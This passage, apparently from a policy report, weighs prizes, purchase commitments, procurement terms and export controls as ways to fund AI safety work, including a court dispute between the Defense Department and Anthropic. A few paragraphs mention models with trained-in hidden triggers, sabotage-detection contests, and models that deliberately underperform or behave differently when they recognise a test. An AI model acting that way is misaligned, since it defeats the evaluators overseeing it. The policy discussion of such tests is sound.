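Tax officials could leave the technical judgement to someone else. The American proposal would let them consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which already develops tests for AI. Another tax proposal relies on outside certification. According to the Tax Foundation, Senator Mark Warner would let companies deduct the full cost of an AI data centre immediately only if it had a high rating under LEED, a private standard for green buildings. But inspectors can measure a building's energy use, and they have rated buildings under LEED for more than 20 years. A certifier of safety research would have to start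 with much vaguer standards, and would probably depend on the same few labs for its experts.

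## Prizes and guaranteed purchases for safety results

A tax credit pays for research whether or not it works, so officials have to check what each experiment was for. With a prize, the government pays only if someone produces a specified result, so it doesn't need to know what the work cost or whether a lab would have called it safety research. It does need a reliable test of the result, and no such test exists for many safety goals.

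### Three ways to pay for a result

A sponsor can announce a prize in advance for the first or best entrant to reach a goal. *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (Kalil, 2006) calls this an inducement prize and contrasts it with a recognition prize, such as the Nobel, which rewards past achievements. Entrants pay for their own research, and most never get the money back. If nobody reaches the goal, the sponsor pays nothing.

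An advance market commitment is a promise to buy or subsidise a product that nobody sells yet, whereas ordinary government purchasing covers products already on the market. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains why a vaccine company might need such a promise. The company has to spend money developing the vaccine and building a factory before it negotiates a price. Buyers know it can't get that money back, so they can push the price down towards the cost of production. A company that expects this may build too small a factory, or never develop the vaccine at all. The commitment addresses this problem by setting the terms before the company invests.

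The third instrument is the priority review voucher, which a company can receive for winning US approval of a drug against a tropical disease, a rare childhood disease or a threat such as anthrax. The voucher cuts the Food and Drug Administration's target for reviewing a different drug from ten months to six, and the company can use it or sell it. *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (GAO, 2020), a report by Congress's audit office, counts 31 vouchers awarded by September 2019. Companies had sold 17 of them, at known prices of $67 million to $350 million. The government pays almost nothing, because the money comes from buyers who want to start selling a profitable drug about four months sooner.

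| Instrument | Who loses if the work fails | When cash arrives | What someone must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | Entrants | After a win, unless there are interim awards | That an entry reached the goal |
| Advance market commitment | The developer, including the cost of its factory | As buyers take delivery | That the product meets the specification and the supplier can make enough |
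| Priority review voucher | The developer | When it sells the voucher or gets another drug to market early | That the first drug is safe, effective and eligible |

An AI version of the voucher would need a government review that labs wanted to speed up. Such a voucher could be worth much more than $350 million. In the deliberately extreme case described earlier, a two-month delay would have cost Anthropic nearly $4 billion of revenue in one quarter. But the voucher would reward a safety result by putting another powerful model on sale sooner, and the lab in the greatest hurry would probably bid the most for it. Reviewers would also have less time. The FDA told GAO that it had to do significant extra work in a shorter period when a company used a voucher.

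### What a $1 billion prize is worth

Suppose a government offers $1 billion for a safety result and OpenAI has a one-in-three chance of winning. The prize is worth about $333 million to OpenAI in expectation, which is less than 1% of the $45 billion in cash it expects to burn in 2026. If the result would take five years, the prize is worth about $166 million today at a 15% discount rate.

OpenAI has even less incentive to do more safety work, because it might win with the research it has already planned. Suppose the planned research has a 25% chance of winning, and another $100 million of compute would raise that to about 33%. The extra compute would add about $83 million to OpenAI's expected winnings, which is less than it costs, so the prize money alone doesn't justify it. When chips are scarce, the same compute could be worth $300 million to OpenAI in other uses, and the expected winnings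 would fall even further short.

The same prize could transform a university group. If the group spends $5 million a year and has a 2% chance of winning, the prize's expected value to it is $20 million, or four years of its budget. *AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026) suggests restricting some prizes to researchers outside the frontier labs, because those researchers care more about the cash.

A team with a 2% chance of winning $1 billion still has to pay salaries in the meantime, and OscarD notes that some researchers will be too poor or too cautious to compete. The US defence research agency, DARPA, eased this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws. It paid seven teams $2 million each after the semifinal, a year before the final (DARPA, 2024). A start-up can also sell shares to investors who think its technology will make money even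 if the company loses the contest.

A $1 billion prize would be large for a lab's internal safety team, enough to pay for about 15 months of safety compute at Anthropic's estimated rate for the first half of 2026. A team in the position of OpenAI's superalignment group could argue at each quarterly review that refusing it chips reduced the company's chance of winning the prize. But the finance department might keep the money, as it might with a tax credit. A sponsor could prevent this by paying the prize into a compute account that only the winning team could use.

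All these calculations assume that the sponsor will still pay years later. To convince labs of this, a government would have to set the money aside at the start, so that a later government couldn't easily cancel the prize.

### Did past rewards lead to new work?

In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts with a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. Poorer countries were projected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply 30 million of these a year would receive 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million, as a subsidy on its first doses. This rewarded companies for building large factories. With a fixed subsidy on every dose, a company with a small factory could eventually have collected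 the whole fund.

GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in 2010, and by 2016 annual deliveries had passed 160 million. Kremer and his co-authors, who helped design the scheme, report that the vaccine has saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They don't attribute all of this to the scheme, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Vaccines suited to poorer countries were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge.

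The evidence is better for the scheme's effect on supply. Gavi, which ran the scheme, also bought rotavirus vaccine over a similar period, without a commitment. In the countries Gavi served, pneumococcal coverage caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. Kremer and colleagues calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if its coverage had grown at the rotavirus pace. The comparison covers only two vaccines, which may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that the money helped to expand production, even though it may have had little to do with the original research.

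Priority review vouchers have a weaker record. GAO found one study of each of the three programmes that drew conclusions about drug development:

- **Tropical diseases:** The programme had no association with more drugs starting trials.
- **Rare childhood diseases:** No more drugs started trials, but eligible drugs were more likely than drugs for rare adult diseases to move from the first phase of trials to the second.
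- **Medical countermeasures:** Of 26 products in trials, 25 already had direct or indirect public support.

By contrast, FDA researchers found that development of drugs for tropical diseases rose significantly after the law passed, mainly for malaria and tuberculosis (Brennan, 2018, *FDA Researchers Find PRV Program Stimulates Tropical Disease R&D*). The study in GAO's review found that tropical disease drugs made up a slightly smaller share of all drugs in development. Both findings could be right if companies were developing more drugs of every kind. After reviewing four studies, Rethink Priorities judged a large, consistent effect unlikely but a small one possible (*Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases*).

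Some vouchers rewarded old work. One went to miltefosine, which had been sold abroad for a decade before its US review, according to AJMC's *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Program Not Spurring Drug Development as Intended*. The economist David Ridley, who helped devise the voucher, told Pharmaceutical Technology that in hindsight he would have excluded drugs that other regulators had approved more than two years earlier. An AI prize would need a similar rule, or a lab could win it with a method it had used privately for years.

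All seven drug companies that GAO interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, and one called them pivotal. This is weak evidence, because the companies had an interest in keeping the programme. The claim is more believable from the small non-profit company that relied entirely on selling its voucher to make its drug available. A reward of about $100 million is more likely to change the plans of a small developer than those of a large one, and the same is probably true in AI.

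The Ansari X Prize shows how much private money a contest can attract. From 1996 it offered $10 million to the first private organisation to fly a reusable crewed spacecraft to 100 km twice within two weeks. Kay (2011) reports in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* that Scaled Composites won in 2004 after spending about $30 million. Since the winner spent three times the prize money, it must have had other reasons to compete, such as fame or the prospect of selling space flights. Those reasons might have been enough without the prize.

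The number of entrants is also a poor measure of effort. Of the 26 teams in the X Prize, only three made any test flights and only the winner tried to claim the money. The organisers had deliberately chosen a prize too small to interest traditional aerospace companies. A prize meant to influence OpenAI or Google would have to be large enough to interest them.

The AI Cyber Challenge is the closest of the four cases to AI safety. It began with 42 teams. In August 2025, the seven finalists' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real software to which the organisers had added flaws. They found 54 of the 63 flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

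Later tests suggest that about half the contest's tasks didn't need a new invention, though the tests took place in easier conditions. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tried standard tools on the same flaws. A fuzzer, a program that feeds software altered inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63. An ordinary coding agent repaired 33 when the researchers gave it proof of each flaw. The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, mostly thanks to language models.

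Between the semifinal and the final, the share of flaws that teams found rose from 37% to 86%. Language models improved over the same year and the organisers changed the rules, so the prize can't explain the whole increase. But it probably drew some new effort, since the winning team, which included students and staff from Georgia Tech and other universities, had been sceptical of AI when the contest began. The frontier labs didn't compete. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 of access to their models, which let outsiders do the work but hardly affected the labs' own budgets.

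None of these four cases can show what would have happened without the reward, which is a common problem in research on prizes. In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) found only one study that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation, and it covered England in the 19th and early 20th centuries. They guess that a large prize typically attracts between two and ten times its value in private money. But some of that money would have gone into the same field anyway, so this ratio doesn't measure how much money the prize added.

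### AI safety prizes so far

Existing AI safety prizes are far too small to affect a frontier lab's budget. These are some of the recent ones:

- **SafeBench:** The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, offered $250,000 for new ways to measure AI risks. Three winners received $50,000 each in 2025, and five others received smaller awards.
- **OpenAI's red-teaming contest:** OpenAI invited outsiders to find harmful behaviour in gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. More than 600 entries came in and 15 teams presented their findings, according to a participant's account, ndurner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*.
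- **The hidden-trigger contest:** The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for working out what set off a secret behaviour that they had trained into a model.
- **The Norm Hardy Prize:** Foresight Institute's *Secure AI* lists this $10,000 award for security that is easy to use, with a deadline in July 2026.

OpenAI expects to burn cash equal to SafeBench's entire prize fund about every three minutes. Grants are also much larger than that fund. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, gave £27 million to 60 alignment projects chosen from over 800 applications (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*).

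AgentDojo, one of the SafeBench winners, measures whether an AI agent can resist attacks and still do its job. Its developers had already presented it at a major conference in 2024 (pratikdhanave, 2025, *AgentDojo wins the Center for AI Safety SafeBench competition*). The contest may have encouraged them to improve it, but they had done much of the work before they won, so SafeBench worked partly as a recognition prize.

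Larger prizes wouldn't necessarily bring better entries. Someone replying to OscarD's essay argued that organisers overrate money and underrate the work of finding entrants and giving them quick feedback. The commenter thought some essay contests with very large prizes had produced less than a popular book-review contest with modest ones. But research that needs thousands of chips, unlike an essay, can't be done without substantial funding.

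### Which safety goals can a prize test?

A prize works best when checking a result is much easier than producing it. OscarD thinks the most promising area is hardware that verifies how a data centre uses its chips. For example, a device might let a data centre run existing models but prevent it from training new ones. Engineers could specify the device's cost, speed and resistance to tampering, then hire attackers to try to defeat it. A government could offer a prize for a prototype and commit to buying a set number of finished devices. The commitment might matter more, since the device's maker would otherwise have few customers for a product that restricts what its owner can do.

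Contests can also test methods for supervising a model that might be working against its users. Organisers could train a strong model to attempt sabotage, then ask entrants to catch it with a weaker model and a fixed amount of compute. The hidden-trigger contest was similar in that only the organisers knew the right answer.

Entrants will still aim for whatever earns points. To guard against this, the AI Cyber Challenge's organisers wrote most of the flaws for the contest, so that language models couldn't have seen the answers in training. They also tested each repair against every team's evidence of the flaw and took points off for inaccurate entries.

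Even so, automatic tests let through many bad repairs. Zhang and colleagues examined 53 repairs by the ordinary coding agent that had passed such tests and found that 20 were wrong. Some stopped the program from crashing without fixing the cause, and others changed what the program did. The finalists had the same problem to varying degrees. About 84% of the winning team's repairs were correct, compared with 32% for the third-place team.

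A sponsor could afford to catch such errors. The researchers checked 110 repairs by hand in two person-weeks, which would cost very little compared with a purse of several million dollars. A sponsor could also pay half the prize when an entry passes and the rest a year later if outside attackers haven't broken it. Entrants would wait longer for cash, so this would suit a company better than a university group.

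Even with hidden tests, a contest about detecting deception may reward entrants who get very good at finding the kind of secret that organisers plant but miss deception that arises by itself in training. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. One of ndurner's entries in the OpenAI contest concerned models that deliberately perform worse when they realise someone is evaluating them.

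OscarD is pessimistic about writing a precise test for alignment. A panel of researchers could instead award a grand prize, perhaps worth billions, once they agreed that someone had solved alignment. But the panel might take years to agree, and a lab deciding how to use its chips this quarter would give the prize little weight. Smaller prizes for intermediate results would affect more decisions, but each would need its own test.

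### Who gets to use a winning method

A sponsor can make publication a condition of the money, as with a subsidy. DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. A university team could easily accept that condition. A frontier lab might refuse if the method also made its models more capable, or if publishing the method would reveal how the lab trains them.

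Kay notes that sponsors often let winners keep the rights to their inventions so they can build a business. In DARPA's 2007 contest for driverless cars, teams that accepted development money kept their rights but gave the government a licence to use their inventions. Arbel suggests letting AI labs patent safety methods but requiring them to license those methods to everyone at a modest, fair price. This would reward the lab without letting it exclude rivals. Labs might still prefer to keep a valuable method secret, because a patent has to explain how the invention works.

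Publication rules can also slow sharing during a contest. A team that expects to win $1 billion has a strong reason to hide its early results, so several teams may waste money on the same failed idea. OscarD proposes interim prizes for teams that share partial results or even promising failures. These would also bring cash to poorer entrants sooner.

A published method may go unused. Finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge built their systems for large cloud clusters, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, but many maintainers of free software need something that runs cheaply on one machine. DARPA and its partner agency added $1.4 million, to be paid only to teams that showed they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. The sponsor of an AI safety prize could likewise hold back part of the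 money until two or three labs had adopted the winning method.

### Medals and league tables

Prestige may be a better reward than cash for companies that already have plenty of money. Kudymowa and her co-authors found that the size of a cash prize was only weakly related to innovation, and that prestigious medals seemed to motivate people more. They also found stronger evidence for recognition prizes than for inducement prizes. After a topic won a scientific prize, more researchers entered the field and published on it. Prestige could matter especially to frontier labs, which compete for safety researchers who care about a lab's reputation.

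Arbel proposes a presidential medal for AI safety. Perhaps three organisations would win it each year, on condition that they published some of their safety practices or tools. A public league table would show which labs had solved recognised safety problems first. Arbel cites two American precedents. The Baldrige award for quality comes with no cash, yet a study for the government agency that runs it estimated benefits of about $820 for every dollar of cost. Workplaces that earn a safety flag from the federal workplace safety regulator have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average.

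A workplace generally needs a low injury rate to qualify for the flag programme, so the 50% gap partly reflects which workplaces got in and is weaker evidence than it looks. The Baldrige estimate is hard to apply to AI because companies keep most of the gains from better management, whereas much of the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe would go to other people.

Arbel argues that labs could game a tax credit but not prestige, because a lab can't consistently fake the technical achievement needed to top a league table. But if safety scores rise with general ability, as Arbel accepts, the lab with the most capable model could top the table without faking anything or doing any more safety work.

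Companies have also won awards by cheating on tests. Green Car Journal, an American magazine, named diesel models from Volkswagen and Audi its Green Car of the Year for 2009 and 2010. Regulators later discovered that the cars' software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen and Audi gave up the awards in 2015, after years of good publicity. An AI model that can detect tests could mislead judges in the same way, even if nobody at the lab intended it.

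A medal from an expert panel would be harder to win by accident than a place in a league table. Judges could ask whether a safety method worked on models it wasn't designed for, and interview the staff who used it. They could also give credit to a lab that published an embarrassing failure, while a league table would only lower that lab's score. But OscarD warns that people can learn what judges like and try to impress them. Large labs have departments that work on their public image. The panel would need access to records that labs usually keep private, and the power to take the medal back.

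## Government and corporate procurement terms

A large customer can make access to a lab's records a condition of buying, so it can see records that a prize panel would struggle to get. It can also ask for changes to the product. Whether the lab agrees depends on how much money it would lose by refusing, what the change would cost, and whether it can make the change for that customer alone.

Customers sometimes want fewer safeguards. In early 2026, the US Defense Department told Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic kept two of them, and the department tried to shut it out of defence work.

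### How a buyer gets a lab to act

The table shows where a buyer can apply pressure. The examples come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in that dispute by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Stage | What a buyer can do | Example from the Defense Department and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Consider only labs with certain clearances | The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting a top-secret facility clearance |
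| Contract clauses | Set out what each side must or may do | A usage policy ruled out two military uses |
| Testing | Try out each model before using it | The department and cloud companies test every new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision |
| Payment | Pay in stages, or only for results | The main agreement had a ceiling of $200 million but no guaranteed total |
| Exclusion | Stop buying, or bar the lab from future contracts | The department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" |

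A lab that refuses a buyer's terms may lose much less than the value of the contract. Suppose a customer pays $100 million a year and wants extra safety tests that would cost the lab $20 million. If the lab has spare chips that it must pay for anyway, losing the customer would cost it nearly the whole $100 million, so it should agree to the tests. If chips are scarce, the lab can sell the same capacity to someone else and has little reason to agree. Buyers have the least power during a shortage, as in 2026, and a subsidy for safety compute also achieves the least then.

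OpenAI might still accept procurement terms that Anthropic would refuse. OpenAI was trying to persuade hesitant investors in late 2026, and a big contract could help with that even if it earned little.

A lab can also meet a buyer's terms without changing what it sells to everyone else. Anthropic makes a separate line of models, Claude Gov, for national security agencies. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic solved this by working with the agency and its suppliers to adapt the model to the agency's work. A government that demanded a more cautious model could get one in the same way while the public kept using the old one.

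Some requirements can't be confined to one customer. If a buyer required a lab to protect its model files from theft, or to test for dangerous abilities before finishing a model, everyone would benefit. But these requirements cost more than ones that apply to a single customer, and the lab would have to weigh that buyer's money against delays or expenses across its whole business.

### Federal purchasing rules

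US agencies buy AI under rules that barely address catastrophic risk. The White House budget office issued two memoranda in April 2025. One, on how agencies use AI, requires them to test a system, assess its likely effects and arrange human oversight before relying on it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The other, on purchasing, requires agencies to be able to monitor a system's performance, avoid depending on one supplier, and stop vendors from training public models on confidential government data without permission.

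A December 2025 memorandum also required language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors must supply documents such as a usage policy and a description of the model's limits. Under the executive order behind the memorandum, an agency can make a vendor that breaks these terms pay the cost of removing its system.

Most of these duties fall on the agency. A lab could satisfy every rule without checking whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon. The April memoranda also exempt national security systems, where a failure could do some of the worst damage.

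On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Defense Department officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A lab that accepts the clause can't forbid any military use of its AI that the law allows.

### The dispute over Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. If the full amount were spread evenly, it would bring in $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The agreement mattered more when Anthropic signed it, since $100 million a year was about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue.

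That autumn, the department wanted to put Claude on its own AI platform and asked Anthropic to lift all restrictions. Anthropic agreed to lift most of them but refused to lift its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It had already allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

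Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, the department would declare it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, the department might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The judge later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

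Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

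The department argued that a private company shouldn't be able to veto lawful military operations. Emil Michael, a department official, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that commanders could phone the company for permission to make an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

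Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it couldn't, because it has no access to a model once the department has installed it, and the government didn't rebut this. The department then warned instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. That worry is harder to dismiss because people can tell so little about a model from outside, but the department conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models.

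Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| Law | What it covers | Ruling | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Sensitive military information systems | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found the designation unlawful on 27 August | Struck down |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Federal purchasing more widely, though here only the Defense Department used it | An appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

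Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its criticism of the government, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The law she examined concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said the department could still choose another supplier.

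The D.C. Circuit judges in Washington gave more weight to the military's judgement. In their *Order* (2026) of 8 April, they declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, the majority held that the department had acted reasonably and had not retaliated. It accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down and make an operation fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

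On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

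### How far an exclusion reaches

Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That would have cost Anthropic at most the rest of a $200 million agreement. It told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least ten times as much.

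Other customers account for the difference. A defence contractor that builds Claude into its software may have to remove it to keep its own contracts. Anthropic expected to lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department. Companies outside defence were also worried. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic how the measures would affect them.

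Unclear rules can extend an exclusion further. The law firm Jones Walker noted that contracting offices were using inconsistent wording when they asked companies to certify compliance. A cautious company might stop using Claude in all its work to avoid signing a false statement.

Hegseth's order to contractors could have been worse for Anthropic than any loss of customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military and supply Anthropic with compute. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic. Anthropic rents nearly all its infrastructure, so it might not have survived if they had chosen the military.

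None of this happened on the scale Anthropic feared. Lin suspended the widest measures within a month, and investors kept backing the company while the other designation was still in force. Anthropic also made the revenue estimates while it was trying to win a lawsuit. Even so, smaller labs will have noticed that a dispute over a modest contract could threaten their whole business.

A threat to exclude a supplier is less convincing when other parts of the government want its product, as some did with Anthropic. In April, officials were discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model for cybersecurity, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. After Lin's ruling, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. But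 Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described an administration not entirely united on the company.

The dispute is mixed evidence on whether purchasing power changes what a lab does. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during ordinary negotiations, so the prospect of more military business may have had some effect. But it kept the two it considered essential, even when the threatened losses grew to billions of dollars. Investors helped it afford to do so. In the month of the ultimatum, Anthropic raised $30 billion, 150 times the ceiling of the disputed agreement. A lab struggling to raise money would have found it harder to refuse.

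Other labs were willing to take the business. Hegseth told Anthropic that many vendors had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the department. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". OpenAI and the department disagreed with him, but the speed of the deal shows how little a buyer may lose when one lab holds out. If every frontier lab had kept the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them, build its own model or force a lab to drop them.

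Buyers who want more safety would have the same advantage over a lab that refused to provide it. But a government can't be relied on to want it. The department with the largest budget for buying AI used its power to remove limits. A later administration could also reverse a safety clause as easily as this one introduced "any lawful use".

### Pre-release testing and export controls

The government found a stronger way to influence labs in June 2026, when an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which labs would give it access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. With early access, officials could look for dangerous abilities that a lab had missed, or get time to fix software flaws that a new model might exploit.

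Thirty days of government testing need not delay a model's release by a month, because a lab could hand over a nearly finished model and complete its own tests while officials ran theirs. The lab would lose sales only if the government needed longer or found a serious problem.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis in Lawfare, concluded that the government had in practice created a licensing system.

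A purchasing contract gives a buyer power only over a lab that wants the buyer's money. The export order applied regardless of how much the government spent, and it affected every customer for the two models at once. Anthropic fought the Pentagon for months over two contract terms, but took the models off the market when the Commerce Department acted. OpenAI's caution over GPT-5.6 suggests labs took later requests more seriously because they had seen what could happen if they refused, so the framework may be less voluntary than its name implies.

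The withdrawal did little visible damage to Anthropic's finances. It lasted 19 days, customers could still use older models, and revenue kept growing quickly in the third quarter. A longer order covering every model would cost the company far more.

Export controls are a blunt way to get safety work done. An export order can stop a lab from supplying a model, but a contract can also require specific work, such as running a particular test or fixing a flaw by a certain date. An order can also serve aims unrelated to safety. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders can't tell whether the framework has made any model safer.

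### What NASA's money did for SpaceX

NASA's commercial cargo programme shows what a government customer can achieve with a company that needs its business. NASA was about to retire the Space Shuttle and wanted private companies to carry supplies to the International Space Station. In August 2006, it agreed to pay SpaceX up to $278 million towards developing a rocket and a cargo capsule. It later added $118 million for further tests, for a total of $396 million.

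SpaceX received the money in fixed amounts as it passed 40 agreed milestones. Some were design reviews, others were engine tests or flights, and a few required the company to raise private capital. If the work cost more than expected, SpaceX had to cover the difference. It invested roughly $450 million itself, slightly more than half of the total.

NASA was willing to end an agreement if a company didn't meet its terms. It had also signed an agreement worth $207 million with another company, Rocketplane Kistler, but ended it in 2007, after paying about $32 million, because the company failed to raise the private money it had promised. NASA used the unspent funds to bring in Orbital Sciences.

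In December 2008, when SpaceX was almost out of cash, NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for 12 deliveries, worth four times as much as all the development payments. SpaceX's small Falcon 1 rocket had failed three times before reaching orbit that September. The contract gave investors a reason to believe that the company's new rocket would have a paying customer. A purchase guarantee for an AI safety product could work similarly, although NASA already knew it needed the deliveries SpaceX was selling.

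NASA left most of the rocket's design to SpaceX and focused on protecting the space station and its crew. SpaceX had to show that no combination of two failures in the capsule could cause a disaster at the station. On its first visit, in May 2012, the capsule flew about 2.5 km below the station and showed that it could receive commands and abort its approach. NASA required these tests before letting the capsule come close enough for the crew to catch it with a robotic arm.

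This oversight had limits. In June 2015, a SpaceX rocket broke up on its way to the International Space Station and destroyed about $118 million of NASA's cargo. SpaceX blamed a strut that had failed well below its rated strength. In its own review, NASA criticised the company for using an industrial-grade part in a critical place without adequate testing. NASA had accepted more risk on the rocket because it carried no people, so it checked the rocket less closely.

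NASA was a pivotal buyer for several reasons. SpaceX had little cash and few other customers, and nobody else needed regular cargo flights to the International Space Station. NASA's engineers understood spacecraft well enough to judge the results. They also controlled the last few kilometres of the journey, so SpaceX couldn't complete a delivery without passing their tests. The safety requirement was also part of the service NASA was buying.

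Few of these conditions hold for a frontier lab. Anthropic has hundreds of large customers, and government evaluators depend on labs for much of their access and expertise. A buyer would have had to pay about $9 billion towards OpenAI's research and development in 2025 to cover the same share of development costs as NASA did at SpaceX, so a $200 million contract can't give a buyer the kind of influence NASA had.

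A government could come closer to NASA's position by buying something that labs don't yet sell, such as a model that can run power stations and comes with much stronger evidence that it will obey its operators. The government could pay part of the cost at each milestone and test the model itself before connecting it to anything important. The money would matter more to a small developer than to OpenAI or Anthropic, and the resulting methods would reach other models only if the contract required the developer to share them.

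### Corporate customers and their insurers

Companies buy far more from Anthropic than the Pentagon ever did, and the largest of them could insist on almost any affordable change.

Corporate buyers have already changed contract terms across the AI industry once. Many worried that they could be sued if a model reproduced copyrighted text or images. Between September and December 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to defend business customers against such claims. Once some had agreed, their rivals could not easily refuse. The promise gave each company a financial reason to reduce copying by its models.

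That worked because the customers themselves faced the lawsuits. To reduce their own losses, they also usually demand security audits, limits on how long the lab keeps their data, compensation when the service fails, and prompt warning of a breach. Some of these precautions help other people too. Better security for a bank's data, for example, may also make it harder for a spy to steal the model.

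Insurers add some pressure by deciding which of a customer's AI losses they will cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A company whose insurer adopts them must bear the risk, buy separate cover or demand better protection from the lab. Specialist insurers have started to sell separate cover. Armilla, for example, has sold policies through Lloyd's of London since 2025 that cover losses when an AI system performs worse than it should.

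An insurer that covers a bank has good reason to test the bank's chatbot for bad advice or leaked account details, but less reason to test the underlying model for abilities the bank will never use. Its influence over the lab that built the model is indirect, since it can raise the bank's premium but has no contract with the lab. If many insurers charged less to customers of a particular model, its lab would gain sales, but the discount would reflect the losses those policies cover.

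The gap between what a precaution is worth to society and what customers would pay for it is largest for catastrophes. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a stranger will use a lab's model to cause $100 billion of harm, and that a bank using the same model would lose $10 million in the disruption. Removing the risk would be worth $100 million a year to society but only $10,000 to the bank, and no more than that to its insurer. If all of Anthropic's roughly 250 largest customers were in the bank's position, together they would pay $2.5 million a year, a fortieth of the value to society.

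Corporate buyers would also pay little to reduce the danger from models that a lab keeps for its own research, because the buyers never use those models. A customer could in principle demand tests of them as a condition of buying the public models, but it would be using its bargaining power for other people's safety when it could have asked for a discount.

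## Conditions attached to compute and its financing

Every model needs compute, including one that a lab keeps for its own research. A government that attaches conditions to chips, data centres or their financing could therefore influence work that customers have no reason to ask about. It can do this in four ways.

| Lever | Who can impose it | What the lab must do | How a breach would come to light |
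|---|---|---|---|
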